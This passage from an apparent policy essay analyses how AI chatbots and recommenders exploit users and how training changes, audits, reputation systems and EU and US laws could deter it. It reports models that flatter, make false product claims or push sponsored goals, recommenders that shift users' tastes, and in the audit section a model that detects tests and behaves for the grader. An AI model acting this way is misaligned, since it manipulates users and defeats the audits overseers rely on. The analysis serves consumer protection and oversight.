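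Evidence from the phone industry suggests that portability can make companies compete harder. American businesses once had to give up their toll-free 800 numbers if they switched phone companies. Brian Viard (2007), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?*, found that AT&T reduced its profit margins on toll-free service once customers could keep their numbers. But chatbot users can't compare the quality of advice as easily as those customers could compare phone bills.

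Someone who uses two chatbots at once can ask both the same question before an important purchase, and may notice when one is pushing a product. They can then shift gradually to the other without starting from nothing. The comparison is less useful if both services earn commission on the same product. If the user moves their complete history to a new provider, it learns at once about weaknesses that it would otherwise have taken months to discover.

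## Design choices and rules that change the payoff

A provider doesn't have to become kinder to stop exploiting its users. It will also stop if exploitation earns less, comes to light more often, drives away more people or brings a large enough fine. The no-exploitation condition has a term for each of these:

g ≤ δx[(1 + k)m/(1 − δ) + F].

Companies can lower g, the extra profit from exploitation, by changing what they train their models to do. Audits can raise x, the chance that exploitation is discovered, and shared records can raise k, the number of other users who leave as a result. Courts and regulators set the penalty, F.

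### Lowering the gain

Training a model on instant approval can teach it to exploit people even when doing so loses the company money. One remedy is to collect ratings later, when users know how its advice turned out.

*RLHS* (2025) tests a version of this in which the customer gives a rating after a simulation of what follows the purchase. In one example, a customer wants the cheapest television that can play 3D movies. A small Llama model trained on immediate ratings claims that all three options can, and recommends the cheapest, at $953. The same model trained on the later ratings points out that the listing for that television doesn't mention 3D, and recommends the cheapest one that has it. Delaying the rating removes the reward for the false claim, because by then the customer would have tried to watch a 3D film.

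A few delayed ratings wouldn't be enough to stop flattery from spreading. In the earlier example of a training loop, users approved of 95% of flattering replies and 50% of the others. Suppose that a month later they would approve of only 20% of the flattering replies and still 50% of the others. Flattery stops spreading only if delayed ratings make up more than 60% of the total, or count for that much in training. Few people will answer a survey about last month's conversation, so a company would probably have to weight each delayed rating heavily or use simulated ones, and a simulation can be wrong about what people would regret.

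Delay also doesn't help with credence goods, whose quality users can't judge even afterwards, and users can be happy with a bad bet that paid off. In the risky-choice experiment by Williams and colleagues, simulated users gave ratings after a good experience, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. A company could deal with some of these cases by showing raters what the user couldn't see, such as options the model left out or the business's hidden instructions.

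Keeping sponsorship out of the model's objective removes a different source of gain. OpenAI does this by choosing ads in a separate system, but a business that builds its own assistant on another company's model can still write a sales goal into the instructions. The model's developer can train it to refuse, but only one of the 15 models Jiang and colleagues tested, GPT-6.1-sol, didn't follow such a goal. An airline that wants to sell vouchers can therefore choose a model that will follow the goal, so a developer that trains its models to refuse protects only the customers of businesses that use them.

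### Penalizing changes in what people want

A recommender can also raise its score by changing its users. If people who love outrage click more than people who love gardening, a system that plans ahead can get more clicks by shifting users' interest from gardening to outrage. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed measuring such changes before launching a recommender and penalizing the suspicious ones.

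Carroll and colleagues first train a model on records of what users saw and chose, and use it to predict how people's tastes would develop under a new recommender. They then propose a short list of "safe shifts", such as the way tastes would drift if the feed were random, and treat large departures from these as suspect, so they don't have to define good tastes. To measure a departure, they take the items a user chose and compare their value under the user's new tastes with their value under the tastes the user would have had with the random feed.

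Suppose a feed that cultivates outrage earns 8 points of engagement from a user, but the same items would be worth only 5 to the person the user would have become without that feed. Another feed leaves the user's tastes alone and earns 6. If the system subtracts the whole difference of 3 from the first feed's score, that feed scores 5 and loses. If it subtracts half, the first feed scores 6.5 and wins. The penalty changes the outcome here only if it is more than two thirds of the difference, and a company that cares about engagement will prefer a small penalty.

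Carroll and colleagues found that, with simulated users, a recommender trained to maximize long-run engagement scored 35% worse on their measure than one that only tried to satisfy users' current tastes. The second recommender scored 40% worse than one trained with the penalty, which still kept users engaged. The penalized system's lead is unsurprising because it was trained on that measure, and none of these results come from real users. More usefully, predictions of users' tastes learned only from past choices were almost as good as predictions made with full knowledge of how the simulated users worked.

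The penalty applies whether a feed corrupts people's preferences or educates them. Someone whose feed introduces them to jazz has also departed from the random-feed baseline, and Carroll and colleagues accept that their approach will flag some harmless recommenders. A random feed also isn't neutral on a platform where half the posts are bait. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), a later paper by Carroll, Foote and colleagues, compares eight ways of defining a system's goal when the system can change what people want. Each either permitted undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical, so there may be no definition that avoids both problems.

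### Why an average score is the wrong test

An audit can raise x even if no user notices anything, but only if it covers the conversations where exploitation occurs. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and two chatbots exploit people in the following share of conversations.

| Users | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Susceptible (2%) | 60% | 2.2% |
| Everyone else (98%) | 1% | 2.2% |
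| Average | 2.2% | 2.2% |

An auditor who checks only the average will give both chatbots the same grade, although chatbot A exploits susceptible users in most of their conversations. A limit on the average could even make things worse. Chatbot A could cut its average to 1.2% by behaving perfectly towards everyone else, without helping the susceptible users.

Auditors can solve this problem by testing the groups separately. Among 500 randomly chosen conversations, only about ten would come from susceptible users. If an auditor runs 100 test conversations with each group, chatbot A will exploit about 60 of the susceptible testers and one of the others. Auditors can also send pairs of messages that differ only in the weakness mentioned, as Jiang and colleagues did with customers who were or weren't short of money.

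The tests should measure effects on people, as those by Akbulut and colleagues did, and not just how manipulative the replies sound. If companies had to publish the results for each new model, journalists and rivals could also compare them.

Auditors have to guess which weaknesses matter, though, and may guess wrong. A capable model may also detect the test and behave the way it predicts the grader would prefer, a tendency that grew during o3's training. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly had software that detected laboratory tests and cut emissions during them. Researchers discovered the problem by measuring emissions on the road.

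For a chatbot, the equivalent of a road test is access to the logs of real conversations. Logs let an auditor look for susceptible users by their outcomes, for example by examining those who spent the most money or time. They also help distinguish steering from honest mistakes. If mistakes about prices are innocent, about as many should favour the customer as the company, and the chance that 17 or more out of 20 would favour the company is about one in 800. Complaints can't be used for this test because people rarely complain about mistakes in their own favour.

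Logs contain people's confessions and details of their illnesses and debts, so auditors would probably have to work inside the company or receive records without names. The company could then influence what they see. Staffing also limits audits. The European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models since August 2026, but its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

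Users' own AI agents can do some of the checking by keeping records of platforms' past claims, as Zheng and colleagues proposed. But the agents learn little if the user buys rarely or can't judge the result.

### Spreading what users learn

With x = 1%, m = 1, g = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, honesty is more profitable than dishonesty even without a fine if each user who finds out and leaves takes about five others with them. That could happen if users' complaints reach people choosing a service.

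An incident database could collect reports of bad recommendations. Fifty similar reports from people in debt would suggest a policy rather than an isolated mistake. Each report would need to include the conversation and a few facts about the user's situation, so that a new user in debt could learn how the service treats people in debt. But people can report only what they notice, and few shoppers in the bookshop experiment noticed concealed persuasion.

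Companies can also corrupt the record by buying favourable reviews of their own services or complaints about a rival's. If 100 of a service's 1,000 reviews report exploitation, buying 1,000 favourable reviews cuts the share of complaints from 10% to 5%. Language models have made fake reviews cheap to write. A US Federal Trade Commission rule has banned their sale and purchase since October 2024, but regulators still have to find them. Accepting reviews only from confirmed customers makes them more expensive to fake.

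Another defence is to give more weight to reviewers who have earned trust. In *Ev-Trust* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), each AI agent that buys services combines its own experience of a provider with other agents' opinions, multiplying each opinion by its trust in the agent that holds it. If it trusts one agent at 0.9 and that agent rates the provider at 0.8, the opinion contributes 0.72 before averaging. A perfect rating from an agent it trusts at 0.1 contributes only 0.1. Providers in the model expect more work and higher pay when others trust them, so they count reputation towards their future income. In the simulations, this drove out fraudulent strategies.

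However, agents in this system judge a reply partly by how closely its meaning matches the request and whether it meets stated requirements such as a price limit. A fluent recommendation of a worse product within the budget would pass both checks. Fake reviewers could also behave honestly until they earn trust and then exploit it, like the con-man described earlier.

### Selection rules for markets of AI agents

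As AI agents begin to choose services for people, their selection rules become a form of reputation. *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) tests how such rules affect what providers say about themselves.

A simulated market used six months of real search requests and 100 websites. Each website has an AI agent that writes a short profile. For every request, the user's agent reads the profiles, picks a few sites, and only then sees what documents they return. Ten of the sites could keep rewriting their profiles to appear in more of the final answers. They could add claims supported by their past results or claims with no support.

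Over 60 days of requests, the ten sites gained 48.6% more exposure while the quality of the selected sites fell. The profiles hardly changed in the last 20 days. No site had a reason to drop its unsupported claims, because doing so would only have reduced its exposure.

Guo and colleagues then gave the user's agent two rules. Under "Credit", a site's profile comes with evidence that the site helped to answer a similar earlier request. Under "Withhold", the agent drops a site that has rewritten its profile if the agent has picked that site at least twice for similar requests and never cited it in an answer. The table shows the quality of the selected sites on a scale from 0 to 100, and the exposure per 100 requests of the ten sites that rewrote their profiles.

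| Market | Quality of selected sites | Exposure of rewriting sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No site rewrites its profile | 51.9 | 5.1 |
| Ten sites rewrite | 50.7 | 7.6 |
| Ten sites rewrite, Withhold only | 50.9 | 7.1 |
| Ten sites rewrite, Credit only | 52.1 | 6.4 |
| Ten sites rewrite, both rules | 52.8 | 7.3 |

Punishment alone achieved little, because removing a bad site doesn't help the agent choose a replacement. With both rules, quality ended up higher than if nobody had rewritten anything, and the ten sites kept about 90% of the exposure they had gained. They also made 43.8% fewer unsupported claims by the end. The rules didn't require anyone to care about honesty, because supported claims became the better way to get picked.

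When the researchers reduced the same history to an ordinary reputation score for each site and ranked the sites by it, quality fell by a further 2.24 points. This is probably because a single score averages across topics, so a site that is excellent on medicine also looks reliable on golf. The same objection applies to a chatbot's star rating, which averages across users.

The gains are small, and the sites in this market wasted people's time but didn't exploit anyone. The rules also reward sites for being cited in an answer rather than for helping the reader, so a site could earn credit for a persuasive page that left readers worse off. The records match similar requests rather than similar people, so a site that treated lonely readers badly and others well would keep its credit. Extending the rules to cover that would require agents to share information about their users' weaknesses.

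### How large a penalty has to be

Penalties matter most when few users find out. Take m = 1, g = 0.5, δ = 0.9 and k = 0, and suppose the chance of exposure is 1%. The condition becomes

0.5 ≤ 0.9 × 0.01 × (10 + F),

so F must be at least 45.6, or about 46 times what the provider earns from an honestly treated user in one period. The table shows how the required penalty depends on the chance of exposure.

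| Chance of exposure per period | Required penalty per exploited user |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 546 |
| 1% | 46 |
| 2% | 18 |
| 5% | 1.1 |
| 5.6% or more | None |

Doubling the chance of exposure from 1% to 2% cuts the required penalty by more than half, so audits can replace a large part of the fine. The calculation assumes that exposure also makes the user leave. If an auditor finds the exploitation and the user stays, the required penalty at a 1% chance of exposure is about 56.

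These penalties are per exploited user, while most laws cap the fine for the whole company. Suppose one period is a year and the provider earns its profit of 1 on revenue of 5 per user. A fine of 7% of annual revenue is then 0.35 per user. If the provider exploited every user, that would be less than 1% of the 46 needed. If it exploited only 2% of users, the fine would be 17.5 per exploited user. The fine would reach 46 only if the provider exploited fewer than about one user in 130. A cap based on revenue therefore deters narrow targeting better than mass exploitation, although mass exploitation is also harder to hide. Companies with large businesses besides the chatbot have more to lose, because the cap is based on their total revenue.

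### The European Union's bans and proposals

The EU's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since February 2025. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, an AI system breaks the first ban if it meets all of these conditions:

- It uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- Its aim or effect is "materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
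- It leads someone to take a decision that they otherwise wouldn't have taken.
- The decision causes, or is "reasonably likely to cause", somebody "significant harm".

The distorting effect is enough, even if the provider didn't intend it. This matters for models that learn during training to manipulate people, though some may argue that the word "purposefully" excludes them.

A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists these as age, disability and a specific social or economic situation, which leaves out loneliness and impatience. This ban also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. The airline customer who was short of money might qualify as vulnerable, but losing $270 probably isn't significant harm, even if the airline does the same to a million people.

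Breaking either ban can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Bureau of AI, *EU AI Act Fines*). Breaches of the separate rules for general-purpose models carry a lower maximum of 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). There is little record of enforcement. Euronews reported in October 2026 that the first test of the EU's AI rules concerned incidents at AI laboratories, not the manipulation of customers (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*).

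The Digital Fairness Act would reach more ordinary cases. The European Commission proposed it on November 11, 2026, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes a general ban on online interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers, with Commission fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for the largest cross-border cases. The rules would apply a year after the act came into force.

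The draft EU Digital Fairness Act would change two definitions. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that continuing to use a service would count as a commercial decision, so a company could break the law by wasting people's time even if it never sold them anything. They also welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. But the draft covers only circumstances "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", which might exclude someone who is merely tired or lonely. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that companies detect and use these passing states.

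For features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and some interactions with AI, the main remedy is an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission considered requiring companies to turn these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models. The default probably matters, because a switch that people must find for themselves will mostly help those who already know they have a problem.

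A second proposal, the KIDS Act of September 2026, would require chatbots open to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, they also couldn't reuse what a child had said in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, points out that dependency can build up over months even if no single message is harmful, which makes it hard to test for before launch. The relevant article of the Act doesn't mention how companies train their models. A provider could remove the features the law describes but keep training on approval, and the model might then learn other ways to keep children talking.

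### American laws and courts

American states have started by regulating companion chatbots. Since November 2025, New York has required companies to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a person, and to refer users who show signs of suicidal thoughts to crisis services. The state can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules, with extra protection for minors, and lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

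Damages per user don't shrink as the number of victims grows. For a free user who brings in $1 a year, $1,000 is far more than 46 times the margin, and for a subscriber who brings in $100, it is ten times the margin. But the California law doesn't ban the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps, such as guilt-tripping users who say goodbye. An early draft would have required companies to prevent unpredictable rewards and other tricks to increase engagement, but legislators removed that requirement. The reminders resemble the labels on sponsored books, which had little effect on what people chose.

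Courts have gone further than legislators in some cases. US law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs have sued over the design of the product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of a lawsuit against the companion app Character.AI proceed. The mother of a 14-year-old heavy user had sued after he killed himself. The judge allowed claims that the app was a defective product and declined, at that stage, to treat its output as protected speech. The company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

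In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child. That same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, less than its average daily revenue, in a case about children's safety. The smaller award may worry companies more, because thousands of similar claims were pending. But to win, users have to realize they were harmed, sue, and prove the cause. If one exploited user in a million won $6 million, the expected penalty would be $6 per exploited user.

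Penalties also look smaller when divided by the number of people affected. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a government case over designs that signed people up for its Prime subscription without clear consent and made it hard to cancel. For the approximately 35 million customers affected, that is roughly $71 each, or five months of fees.

### Costs and side effects

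Many of these rules impose fixed costs, which weigh most on small companies. An audit that costs $500,000 adds $5 per user for a service with 100,000 users and a twentieth of a cent for one with a billion. CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026) argues that the Digital Fairness Act has to balance consumer protection against competitiveness. If regulation leaves users with fewer services to switch to, they lose some of the protection that competition gave them. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring audits only for services above a certain size, as long as small companion apps with very dependent users still face some oversight.

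Reputation rules can also favour incumbents, since a newcomer has no record. In the market that Guo and colleagues simulated, though, the ten most visible sites had a smaller share of the exposure under the new rules than when no site rewrote its profile. But all 100 sites were there from the start, so the experiment didn't test whether a new site could gain exposure.

Rules against manipulation can also block useful persuasion. Streaks can keep people practising Spanish as well as scrolling, and a chatbot is safer if it keeps a record of the suicidal thoughts a user mentioned yesterday. Suppose an automatic filter matched the accuracy of the detector built by Jiang and colleagues, classifying 79% of both exploitative and harmless advice correctly. If 2% of the advice it screened were exploitative, about 93% of what it blocked would be harmless. This is a good argument for off switches and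 for audits of patterns across many conversations, rather than automatic filtering of each reply.

Companies also object that existing law already covers much of this. PYMNTS's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports an analysis that found considerable overlap with earlier EU rules on consumer protection, platforms and data. The overlap is real, but the earlier rules haven't stopped the practices. Kitson (2026), in *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*, cites official data that 97% of popular platforms use manipulative designs and that problematic digital practices cost European consumers €10.3 billion a year. According to the European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act*, the Commission partly blames weak enforcement. At a 0.1% chance of exposure, the penalty in the worked example would have to be 546 times the yearly margin to deter violations, so another ban would change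 little unless regulators also hired people to look for them.
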